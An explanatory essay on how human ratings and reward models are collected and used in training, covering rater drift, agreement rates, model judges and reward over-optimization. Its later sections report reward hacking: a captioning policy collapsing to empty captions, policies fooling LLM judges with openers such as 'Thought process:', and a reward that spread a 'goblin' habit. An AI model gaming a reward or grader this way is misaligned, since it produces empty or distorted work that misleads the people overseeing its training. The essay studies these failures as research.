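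The rise in ratings probably came from changes at Netflix, such as a new rating form or recommendations that led people to movies they enjoyed more, since half a million people wouldn't all start liking movies more in the same month. The mix of raters may also have changed. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) reports that five customers each rated more than 10,000 movies, while many rated fewer than five. Changing the rating form doesn't always affect ratings, however. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how the film site MovieLens removed the legend explaining what each number of stars meant, and the broad trends did not change.

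Koren also found that movies get higher ratings as they age. This may be because the people who seek out an old movie are the ones who expect to like it, so an average rating can drift even if no rater changes their mind.

Koren's remedy was to model the drift. The basic prediction adds adjustments for the movie and the person to an overall average. In his example, the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than most movies, and a critical viewer called Joe gives 0.3 less than most people, so the predicted rating is 3.9. Koren then let the adjustments change over time. If Joe becomes less critical and his adjustment goes to zero, the prediction rises to 4.2, and a four-star rating that would have been slightly above the old prediction is slightly below the new one.

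Koren also tried a simpler remedy, which was to give older ratings less weight. His predictions got worse the faster he reduced the weight of ratings as they aged, and were best when he didn't reduce it. Much of what people liked years ago still helped predict what they and others would like later.

Google deliberately changed its raters' standards by revising their manual in May 2019 and several times since. In December 2022 it told raters to look for first-hand experience as well as expertise, and in January 2025 it told them to give the lowest rating to pages filled with AI-generated text that shows little effort or originality. A page can lose points after such a revision even though neither the page nor the rater has changed, so scores from before and after a revision are hard to compare. The safe method is to have raters judge the old and new versions of the search engine in the same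 week with the same manual, as in a side-by-side experiment.

People building recommenders therefore knew about drift ten years before 2019, and Google's staff were deliberately causing some of it. Developers of chat models mostly did not collect the data needed to study it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that the most widely used preference datasets rarely include repeat ratings of the same output by the same person, and lack the timing information needed to detect drift.

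### What Google's raters couldn't judge

Google also knew that its raters had blind spots. Oard quoted internal documents from 2018 and 2021 that list several. Raters may not understand technical queries, and they can't accurately judge how popular something is. They also undervalue fresh results, because they don't always notice that a query calls for them or don't know what was happening when the user typed it. A rater who sees "nice pictures" a month after the attack in Nice has no particular reason to think of France. Adding more raters doesn't correct that error if they also see the query a month late, but live clicks can.

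The way Google set up its rating tasks caused other errors. Its raters judged all results as they would appear on a phone, and a Google document from August 2020 says that on desktop computers, "Google is comparable to Bing". According to another document from that year, Bing had produced the pages Google copied for its raters without knowing the user's location, which made Google look much better. When raters compared live pages, Bing showed maps and listings. Oard, the government's witness, chose these passages to argue that Google's measurements overstated its lead. The errors may still help explain why consumers had trouble seeing that lead in the 2019 side-by-side test.

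People inside Google foresaw blind spots like these, and the company checked the raters' score against other metrics and live experiments. The problem with technical queries is harder for a chatbot developer, because users ask for working code or an explanation of a blood test, and a rater without the relevant training may prefer whichever answer sounds more competent.

### Whether comparisons are steadier than stars

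Developers of chat models mostly chose pairwise comparisons, which should solve part of the drift problem. If a rater becomes harsher about everything, both outputs' scores fall by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only that difference. Comparisons don't help when the rater starts caring about different things, or when a bias, such as a preference for long answers, favors one output.

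Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether people judge translations more consistently by comparing them than by rating them. Star ratings had just failed in the eBay study, which Kreutzer also worked on, and the researchers wanted to know whether a better way of collecting feedback would help. They used machine translations of German sentences from TED talks into English. Sixteen university students rated 800 translations from one to five, and 14 others chose between the same translations in pairs, with "no preference" as an option. A quarter of the material appeared twice. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

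| Type of feedback | Agreement between raters | Agreement of raters with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Five-point ratings, adjusted for each rater | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 0.24 | 0.51 |

The adjustment subtracts each rater's average and divides by that rater's spread, so a four from a harsh student counts for more than a four from a generous one. After the adjustment, the ratings agreed slightly better than the comparisons did. Students who made comparisons were more self-consistent than those who gave ratings, but with so few people that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.16).

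The choice of raters mattered more. When Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the eight most self-consistent students who rated translations, agreement on the adjusted ratings rose from 0.28 to 0.51. Among the students who compared translations, keeping only the five most self-consistent raised agreement from 0.24 to 0.39. The students found comparing a little easier overall, but struggled when both translations were similar or equally bad. A reward model learned more from the adjusted ratings than from the comparisons.

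One small study of translation can't establish whether ratings or comparisons are more reliable for chat. The adjustment also assumes that each rater's average stays constant, so over months a developer would need something like Koren's version, which lets the average change over time. But when chat developers chose comparisons, the existing evidence gave them no strong reason to think that comparisons were more reliable.

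### How often chat labelers agree

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) said that nobody had evaluated the reliability of the comparisons in the early language-model work. That criticism was a bit unfair to Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, whose summarization paper that year reported that its researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. In the InstructGPT paper (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported 73% agreement among the labelers who produced the training data and 77% among a separate group. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found about 63% agreement between their researchers and their crowdworkers.

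A coin would agree with another coin half the time, so these figures are lower than they sound. Suppose a share p of labelers prefers the more popular answer in every pair. Two labelers chosen at random then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If two labelers agree 73% of the time, and every pair is equally difficult, each labeler picks the more popular answer about 84% of the time. Even a perfect reward model that always picked the more popular answer would therefore match an individual labeler no more than 84% of the time. At 63% agreement, the limit is about 75%. Real pairs vary in difficulty, which makes both limits somewhat lower.

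Labelers may disagree because they have different tastes or because each would answer differently on another day, and agreement rates combine the two. Only retesting the same people can separate these causes, and researchers have begun to do this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ChatGPT users compared two replies to their own past questions. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called a reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

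The sample is tiny, and a switch to "about the same" presumably counted as a change. Still, these people agreed with themselves after three days about as often as OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other, which suggests that much of the disagreement between labelers comes from each labeler's own inconsistency. The researchers responded by keeping only the "much better" judgments for their models, which left 291 pairs out of 821 usable judgments.

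Other recent repeat tests fall in a similar range. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two chat replies were, and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. They repeated their exact rating for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases and for similarity in meaning in 19. They also gave identical replies the top score in 46 of 48 checks. Such easy checks catch careless raters but are little help in measuring how steady careful raters are when the choice is close.

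### Ratings without a settled opinion

Ghafouri and colleagues think that some of the inconsistency arises because people often have no preference until somebody asks for one. Survey researchers have known this since 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question at different times.

In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies out of 100, one participant scored the same exchange, a hello and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100. Participants often saw replies from several models at once, so this one may have been scoring the greeting relative to the other replies. Koren had warned about the same problem in star ratings. The score of 50 would be of little use for training a reward model that saw only the greeting.

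In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same person rated differently worded versions of the same request, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that the inconsistency is biased. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average, and dropping the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. If they are right, averaging won't remove the bias. But some of the pattern may come from the scale. Someone who rates almost everything 100 will be consistent, so filtering for consistency tends to keep people who find everything harmful. Nobody has yet shown that a reward model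 trained on the filtered ratings is better.

### Drift within a session, and between days

A few 2026 studies follow individual annotators through their work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses labels from 2,571 crowdworkers who each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories. Each photograph has a right answer, which the workers chose 95% of the time overall. One worker improved over the first images, was nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. This worker passed eight of ten attention checks. The researchers picked such workers because their drift was easy to see, so the example doesn't show how common such drift is.

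*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of an overused figure of speech in research papers, had two annotators label sentences, with 80 hidden repeats. One annotator gave the same label again on 61 of the repeats, and the other on 67. One annotator called 5.6% of the recent sentences annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which the annotators labeled on a different day. The sentences came in random order, so the change was in the annotator. The rate was flat within each batch and jumped between them, much like the jump at Netflix. Hidden repeats and random order take very little effort, and a developer who spreads labeling over months could use both.

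In chat, ratings can also drift for a reason that the caption test could not have detected. In 2024, Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched nine people who build products on language models as they graded outputs and wrote down their criteria. The participants needed criteria in order to grade, but they kept revising them as they read more outputs. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and doubt that people can fully define some criteria before seeing the model's outputs.

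Koren had already described customers whose three-star ratings changed meaning over time. Language models add another cause of drift, because the policy keeps producing new kinds of output, and each new kind can change the standard by which people judge it. Comparisons collected early and late in a project may therefore measure somewhat different things, even with the same people and the same instructions.

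### When the raters are experts

Hiring experts should help with technical blind spots, but whether the experts agree with each other depends on the task. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to judge research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal from one to five, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then measured how often one researcher's preferences matched those of the two researchers in the other pair.

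| Judgments included | Agreement | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 370 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 353 |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 76 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 65 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% | 19 |

Before discussion, the experts agreed about as often as they would by chance. Discussion did not increase agreement overall. Agreement rose only for the minority of judgments that researchers felt sure of. The final benchmark has 92 pairs, drawn mostly from proposals on different questions, with estimated agreement of 77%. A more common measure gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

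The recorded discussions partly explain why the experts disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both found the text confusing. A second reading can fix those problems. But 23% of cases came from different expectations about how a technique would work, and 21% from different views of what makes research worthwhile. Baig and colleagues recommend keeping researchers closer to their own specialties, which might reduce the disagreements over how a technique would work.

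Filtering for confidence gives a cleaner test, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used the same approach, but it leaves no data on close calls. A reward model trained on the remaining data still scores close calls, and the policy will train on those scores as if they were reliable.

### Raters who use a model, and models that replace raters

In 2019 developers could assume that a human rating came from a human. Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West tested this in 2023 by paying crowdworkers to summarize medical abstracts, and estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up study, about 30% used one. Asking workers not to, and making it harder with measures such as disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. Both tasks involved writing. People who only click on the better of two answers save less effort by asking a chatbot,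 but RLHF developers also pay people to write example answers and explanations.

Language models may leave traces in such data. For *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label them, then repeat the task months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. Three families of language models did not show this pattern consistently, and Shvets proposes that suspiciously stable labels could reveal that a machine produced them. With evidence from only one reader and three myths, the proposal is not yet an established test. It also reverses developers' usual assumption that consistency is a sign of good data.

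Raters' use of chatbots had no real precedent in captioning or search. Earlier raters could be lazy or careless, but their mistakes were mostly independent. If a third of raters consult the same chatbot, many will make the same mistakes, and collecting ten answers per item will no longer average those out.

Developers have also replaced raters openly. In 2023 Paul Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft described how Bing used language models to label search results for relevance. They first collected careful judgments from real searchers about their own searches, then wrote a prompt that made the model agree with those judgments. The model's labels were better than those of hired raters, at a fraction of the cost, and let Microsoft train better rankers. Using searchers' own judgments addresses an old weakness of search rating, which is that hired raters can only guess what the searcher wanted.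 But the model's accuracy also changed when the researchers paraphrased the prompt, so it was sensitive to wording, as Ghafouri and colleagues found people to be.

Chat developers moved in the same direction. Anthropic had already trained a model on AI judgments of harmlessness in 2022. The next year, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges on 85% of chat comparisons, excluding ties, while the humans agreed with each other on 81%. This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 judged better than people, because a model can beat human agreement simply by being less erratic than one person. By the formula above, if two people agree 81% of the time, a judge that always sides with the majority could reach about 89%.

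On harder or more personal questions, newer models have done worse. Claude Fable 5, the best model Baig and colleagues tested, matched the experts' choices 60% of the time. The other models scored so close to 50% that guessing could explain their results. Changing the order of two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model that could see a user's stored memories predicted the user's choice 59.6% of the time. It also chose personalized replies much more often than users did. With ordinary instructions, users preferred the impersonal reply 42% of the time and the personalized one 39%.

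A developer can cancel a model judge's order effect by asking twice, with the order swapped, and averaging the ratings. Asking repeatedly doesn't remove the judge's preference for personalized replies and only measures it more precisely. A model judge's ratings don't drift from fatigue during a session, but every rating can shift at once when the developer upgrades the judge. Unless the developer runs the old and new judges on the same outputs, that shift will look like a change in the system they are judging.

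## Training against a learned copy of the rater's judgment

Even if a developer picks a good signal and the raters are consistent, a reward model fitted to their ratings will make errors of its own. If the developer uses the model only for grading, each error affects only one grade, but when a policy is trained against the model, it will produce more of whatever the model overrates.

Google researchers ran into an extreme case of this in 2019, while trying to find a use for old caption ratings.

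### Two ways to learn from old caption ratings

Research teams often pay people to rate captions, then use the ratings only to report averages. In *Reinforcing an Image Caption Generator Using Off-Line Human Feedback*, Sharma, Levinboim and colleagues (2019) used the individual ratings to train a captioning model. They expected the low ratings to be especially useful because they identify captions that a model gives high probability but people judge to be bad. Ordinary captioning datasets don't include such examples, only captions to imitate.

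They began with a baseline model trained by imitation on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of about 3.3 million web images and their attached descriptions. The ratings were volunteers' yes/no answers from the Caption-Quality dataset. Their training portion had about 130,000 rated captions, roughly twice as many as the version Levinboim and colleagues describe.

The objective was to maximize the average rating of the captions the model writes. For each caption it considers, the method changes the model by

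(rating − b) × (the direction that makes this caption more likely),

where b is a typical rating. If b is 0.65, a caption rated 0.9 becomes more likely, with a weight of 0.25. A caption rated 0.25 becomes less likely, with a weight of 0.40.

This requires a rating for every caption the model tries, but people had rated only a tiny fraction of the captions it could write. The researchers tried two ways around the problem.

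The on-policy method let the model write new captions and used a reward model, the rating estimator, to predict how people would rate them. The estimator combined features of the image with an encoding of the caption from BERT, a pretrained language model. Its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.52 with people's ratings of test captions, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

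The off-policy method has no estimator and learns only from captions that people had rated. Other models wrote those captions, so the method multiplies each change to the model by an importance weight, which is the probability that the current model would write the caption divided by the probability that the training procedure picks it. If the model would write a caption 2% of the time and the procedure picks it 20% of the time, the weight is 0.1. A bad caption therefore has more effect the more likely the model is to write it. The procedure occasionally picks a caption that nobody has rated, but it gives that caption a rating of b, so the model doesn't change.

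Both methods kept some ordinary imitation in every update:

total change = α × (change from ratings) + (change from imitating Conceptual Captions).

Raising α gives the ratings more weight. As controls, the researchers trained two models by imitation alone, adding the better-rated captions to the training data.

Six people then judged whether each model's captions for 1,000 new images were good. Three professional raters also compared each caption with the baseline's. In the last three columns of the table below, a score of 100 would mean that every rater found every caption much better than the baseline's.

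| Training | Judged good | More informative | More correct | More fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 66.23% | – | – | – |
| Imitation, adding captions above a 0.5 cutoff | 66.68% | +1.78 | +0.18 | +0.10 |
| Imitation, adding captions above a 0.7 cutoff | 65.83% | +0.70 | +0.68 | +0.23 |
| On-policy, with the rating estimator | 65.97% | −0.33 | −0.35 | +0.08 |
| Off-policy, with true ratings | 68.42% | +7.45 | +5.90 | +1.69 |

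The margin of error on the share judged good is about 0.6 points, so only the off-policy method clearly beat the baseline. Its gain was a modest 2.19 points (the paper prints 3.19, apparently an error). The method also beat the baseline with raters other than the volunteers who supplied the training data, and on questions about correctness and fluency that those volunteers had never answered.

The low ratings seem to account for most of the off-policy method's effect. The imitation controls learned from the well-rated captions in the same dataset, and more than half of their captions were identical to the baseline's, compared with fewer than 16% for the off-policy method.

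### The empty caption that scored above 0.9

In this comparison the estimator did no measurable harm. The researchers then varied α and had people judge captions for 200 of the images. As α rose, the off-policy captions improved and the on-policy ones got worse. At α = 100 the on-policy model wrote the same caption for every image, either an empty string or a lone period. The estimator scored that caption above 0.9, which amounts to predicting that over 90% of people would call it good.

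The estimator could make this mistake despite its respectable correlation because that correlation was measured on captions written by trained models, which could be wrong or dull but were still recognizable captions. Nobody had rated an empty caption, so nothing in the training data pushed its score down. The estimator may have learned to take points off for wrong details, which an empty caption doesn't have, but the paper doesn't test this.

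A correlation also mostly reflects typical captions, so it can miss rare errors that training finds by searching for the highest score. Suppose one possible caption in a million is scored far too high. A test set of 7,000 captions has less than a 1% chance of containing one, and a single case would hardly change the correlation anyway. A policy that writes and scores captions millions of times will probably produce one and then learn to write it more often. So even a correlation of 0.9 wouldn't have ruled out the collapse. The imitation term had been restraining the policy, but at α = 100 it had only a hundredth of the weight of the ratings.

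The researchers added rules to the estimator to catch some of these cases, but concluded that others would keep emerging during training. The off-policy method avoided this failure because it learns nothing from unrated captions, but this also limits it to learning about captions that earlier models generated.

The comparison wasn't perfectly even, because the estimator took up so much memory that the researchers had to cut the on-policy batches to a quarter of the size. They say their conclusion may not be definitive. They also point out that the estimator was frozen. In a generative adversarial network, the model that judges outputs trains alongside the model that produces them, so it can learn to reject outputs that exploit its earlier errors.

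### A learned reward that worked

A year later, OpenAI researchers got good results from the approach that had failed for captions. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a reward model scored each new summary.

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI was much more careful about label quality than the captioning team could be with its volunteers. An earlier OpenAI project had produced summaries that its labelers liked but its researchers thought were poor. This time the labelers went through paid training, asked questions in a shared chat room, and wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post. On one set of pairs they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed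 with each other. Most batches also repeated one kind of comparison to check whether the raters' judgments drifted, and the results stayed about constant. The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons.

Both the policy and the reward model started as copies of a language model that could already summarize. The policy was trained with a KL penalty weighted at 0.05. Stiennon and colleagues write that the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing to a single kind of answer and keeps its summaries close to those the reward model saw in training. The captioning model at α = 100 had failed in both ways.

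People preferred the summaries written by the policy with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by the Reddit users 61% of the time. The rate was 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation. For a policy with 6.7 billion parameters, it was about 70%, or about 65% after adjusting for its longer summaries.

The researchers also deliberately over-optimized policies against an earlier version of the reward model, using different KL penalties, and had labelers compare the results with the Reddit users' summaries. The summaries improved with light optimization but got worse with more, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences. Published samples from a policy at a KL distance of 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the final policies, were long and odd but still gave the rough gist of the post. This failure is much milder than an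 empty caption, probably because the policy produced better text to begin with, though the tasks are too different to be sure.

Some of the reward models' flaws were visible before any policy was trained against them. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the new version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while other people preferred it about three-quarters of the time. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, the smaller reward model usually scored a summary higher after someone added "What should I do?" to the end. Many Reddit posts ask for advice, but these didn't. The larger reward model made this mistake on only about a quarter of the summaries. Doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1.

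The larger reward model was also less accurate on the trained policy's summaries, matching labelers' choices on 62% of pairs from the final policy compared with 70% of pairs from the imitation model. Labelers' agreement with each other fell too, from 71% to about 60%, so much of the drop probably came from the pairs being harder to judge rather than from the problem seen in captioning. At a KL distance of 14, the reward model still predicted a labeler's choices between the policy's summaries about as well as another labeler did.

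### Where quality peaks

Every point on that curve cost money because people had to judge the summaries. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) mapped the curve cheaply by replacing the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores counted as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized against the small models and checked the results with the gold model.

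They measured distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL distance. For best-of-n, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one, the gold score followed

R = d × (α − β × d).

For reinforcement learning it followed

R = d × (α − β × ln d).

Here α is roughly the rate at which quality improves at first, and β is how quickly the improvement wears off. This α is unrelated to the α in the captioning paper.

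The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5. The KL distance for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of answers, so each distance corresponds to a value of n.

| Answers to choose from | KL distance | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.20 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| about 568,000 | 12.25 | 3.5 | 1.05 |

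Almost the whole benefit comes from the first 147 answers. Going on to 1,400 adds very little, and going far beyond that does harm.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the peak is 1.79, at d = 4.5, or a KL distance of about 20. At twice that d, the score drops to 1.10. If β is 0.3 instead, the peak rises to 3.09, at a KL distance of about 106. Gao and colleagues found that β fell steadily as the reward model got larger, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed. A larger reward model therefore allows more optimization before quality falls, but on this formula quality still falls eventually.

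Gao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error behind these curves: random noise, and errors on answers unlike those in the training data. If a reward model's score is true quality plus random error of the same variance, an answer that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. This noise makes the gains smaller than they look, but it can't make quality fall as the score rises. The fall comes mostly from the second kind of error, of which the empty caption was an extreme case. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

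One riddle from the paper shows both the effect and a weakness of the method. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the reward model had 12 million parameters. Its top-scoring answer out of 10 was "A sponge", which the gold judge gave 0.48. Its top-scoring answer out of 100 was a description of a tornado. The reward model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. Out of 30,000 answers, the top-scoring one was a definition of a pothole, which the gold judge gave 0.55. That is higher than its score for the sponge, so the gold judge isn't very good at riddles. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves leave out the gap between the labels and what people want, which is an additional source of error when the raters are human.

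They also tested whether a larger policy over-optimizes sooner. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at nearly the same KL distance. This is mildly reassuring about larger models, but the test covered only two sizes, and neither policy was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

In these experiments, the KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve without raising the curve, so the researchers could have got the same gold score by ending training sooner. They warn that this may depend on their settings. If the result holds more widely, the Reddit summaries were protected because the policy stayed close to where it started, and the penalty was one way to keep it there.

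How close is close enough depends on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They argue, with a proof for a simplified case, that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√ min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance allowed. Once K exceeds ln M, further optimization has no more information to draw on. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises ln M from 6.4 to 12.6. So 500 times as much data justifies only about twice the KL distance, and it raises the square root by about 40%. In the data, ln M without the square root fits nearly as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but the growth is clearly slow. Aouad and colleagues chose among answers that a fixed policy had already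 written, and they list human preferences and actual policy training as things still to test.

### Stale reward models

A reward model is trained on people's labels of what the policy wrote at the time. As training changes the policy, the reward model becomes less accurate on the policy's new outputs. Search had less of this problem in 2019 because a ranking system can only rank pages that already exist.

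Stiennon and colleagues dealt with staleness by updating their data between reward models. The data for the last one included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from policies trained against the previous one, so it contained examples of what those policies wrote when optimized for a high score.

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators compared answers in weekly batches, eventually making 1.4 million comparisons. Meta's researchers warn that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it isn't trained on answers from the newest chat model, so they collected fresh comparisons with the latest version before each round of training. They went through five versions of the chat model this way. They also started each reward model from a version of the chat model, so that both would have the same knowledge. A reward model with less knowledge may reward made-up facts because it can't tell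 them from correct ones.

In the early rounds, Meta trained each version only on the best answers from the version before. As a side effect, the third version got worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding the top answers from all earlier versions to the training data.

Gao and colleagues estimated how much refreshing the reward model helps. If a policy covers a distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each, their formula adds β × d × ln k to the gold score. In the earlier example, with β at 0.4 and d at 4.5, refreshing once at the halfway point would add 1.24 to a score of 1.79. This is optimistic because it assumes that every new reward model is as good for its step as the original was for the first, and the formula can't hold for very short steps. Refreshing also removes none of the loss from ordinary noise. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026),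 a survey, cites work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeated retraining slowed over-optimization, but each round gained less than the one before.

Fresh labels are also slow to collect, so some researchers update the reward model without them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes small, frequent updates that use information from the policy during training. It argues that most earlier remedies leave this information unused while the policy goes on exploiting the same weaknesses. Such updates can give the reward model information about changes in the policy, but not about what people think of the new outputs.

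### Recent failures

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another policy that learned to earn reward with nearly empty answers. The policy was being trained to solve problems, and a language model with 72 billion parameters judged whether each answer was correct by comparing it with a reference solution. Partway through one run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had stopped solving the problems and was writing openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge marked as correct.

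The researchers then gave ten such empty answers to a range of judges. "Thought process:" fooled Llama 3 70B and the judge from the failed run around 60% to 90% of the time. Answers containing only punctuation, such as a colon, fooled GPT-4o up to 35% of the time. Some judges did much better. On one of the five test sets, no answer fooled OpenAI's o1 more than 3.4% of the time or Claude 4 more than 4.1% of the time. Larger judges were often easier to fool than medium-sized ones.

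These judges had read vastly more text than the 2019 estimator and were given the right answer, but they still accepted empty answers, perhaps because people rarely submit something like a colon as a solution. To fix this, the researchers took 20,000 machine-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these fragments wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained judges almost never accepted the ten empty answers, none of which had been among the fragments, and they agreed with people as well as before on real answers. They may still have other gaps, and the researchers suggest looking next at phrases that usually come at the end of a solution, such as those in which a model checks its own work.

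A collapse like this is easy to notice, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward error too small to cause one. After the company launched GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI first looked into it in November 2025 and did not find it alarming. The word became more common with GPT-5.4, and an optional personality called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

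OpenAI traced this to a reward meant to encourage that personality's playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, although the reward had never applied to them. OpenAI thinks some rewarded answers were used as examples in later training, which taught the next model to write more answers like them. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it had the habit too.

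Mentions of goblins are harmless, but the same process would work with a habit that users can't spot. The captioning collapse was obvious because it affected every image, whereas in the goblin case each answer was fine on its own, and only counting words across many answers revealed the problem.

Gao and colleagues did not test whether a policy might work out what the grader rewards and aim for that. OpenAI has since described a test for this, which trains a model to believe that its grader rewards a certain habit, such as a particular style of code, and that the user or the company's leadership wants the opposite. Without that conflict, a model might adopt the grader's style simply because it assumed the user liked it too.

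### Whether a test score predicts a useful reward model

The captioning estimator had a decent test score but was useless for training, so developers need a better way than test scores to choose a reward model. Meta's researchers, however, wrote in 2023 that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model translates directly into a better chat model. Their helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 63% of pairs overall, 81% of pairs where annotators had called one answer significantly better, and 55% of pairs where they saw hardly any difference.

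Later evidence suggests that how well a benchmark predicts a reward model's performance depends on how developers use the model. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of reward models, strongly predict how well a reward model picks the best of several answers, which makes sense because the benchmark tests something close to picking among a policy's ordinary answers. For reinforcement learning, it matters more whether the reward model and the policy come from the same family of models. The paper also cites a finding by Razin and colleagues that the spread of a reward model's scores matters as well as its accuracy. If a reward model ranks answers correctly but gives them all nearly the same score, the policy has little to learn from.

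*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks of how well reward models capture individual users' tastes. It checked whether each benchmark ranked reward models in the same order as the policies trained with them. For reinforcement learning, the rank correlations were 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37, the highest being for the paper's own benchmark. All three are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if only six reward models were ranked. If so, chance could explain all three, and the results are better evidence that nobody has a good predictor of policy performance than that one benchmark is better than the others.

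A more promising idea is to check the reward model's reasons. Many recent reward models are language models that write an explanation and a verdict, while older ones output only a single number. *R-Align* (2026) found that the share of correct verdicts only weakly predicted the quality of the trained policies. A score that also measured whether the reasons were sound had a 0.947 correlation with policy quality on one benchmark. A reward model can pick the better of two answers just because that answer is longer, and the verdict alone doesn't reveal this. A policy trained on such verdicts will learn to write longer answers.

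*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) treats the difference between a reward model's test accuracy and the quality of the policies it trains as well established. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tells students to test the finished system with held-out human judgments and with prompts designed to break it, because a high reward score is not enough. The captioning team ran the first of these tests in 2019, when it had new raters judge the outputs, and found that the estimator hadn't helped.

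### How much the captioning experiment foresaw

Sharma and colleagues were right that the main danger is that a reward model can be very wrong about outputs unlike those people have rated. The same error appeared in over-optimized summaries, in Gao and colleagues' curves and in the 2025 judges. Sharma and colleagues were also right that it helps to keep the policy's outputs close to rated examples. The KL penalty does this by limiting how far the policy moves, and Meta's weekly labeling does it by collecting ratings of the policy's recent outputs.

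A learned reward can work for a system that writes its own sentences, although the captioning results suggested otherwise. Within a year, people preferred summaries from a model trained on a learned reward to summaries written by people. The captioning work already had a frozen pretrained language model in its estimator and an imitation term that anchored the policy. OpenAI's researchers had much stronger pretrained models, more careful labels, a penalty on each output that strayed from the starting model, and comparisons of what the optimized policies wrote. No experiment has shown which of these changes explains the better results. The over-optimized summaries suggest that the strong starting model made failures milder. But the policy and judge in the 2025 collapse were both stronger still, so pretraining can't fully explain the improvement.

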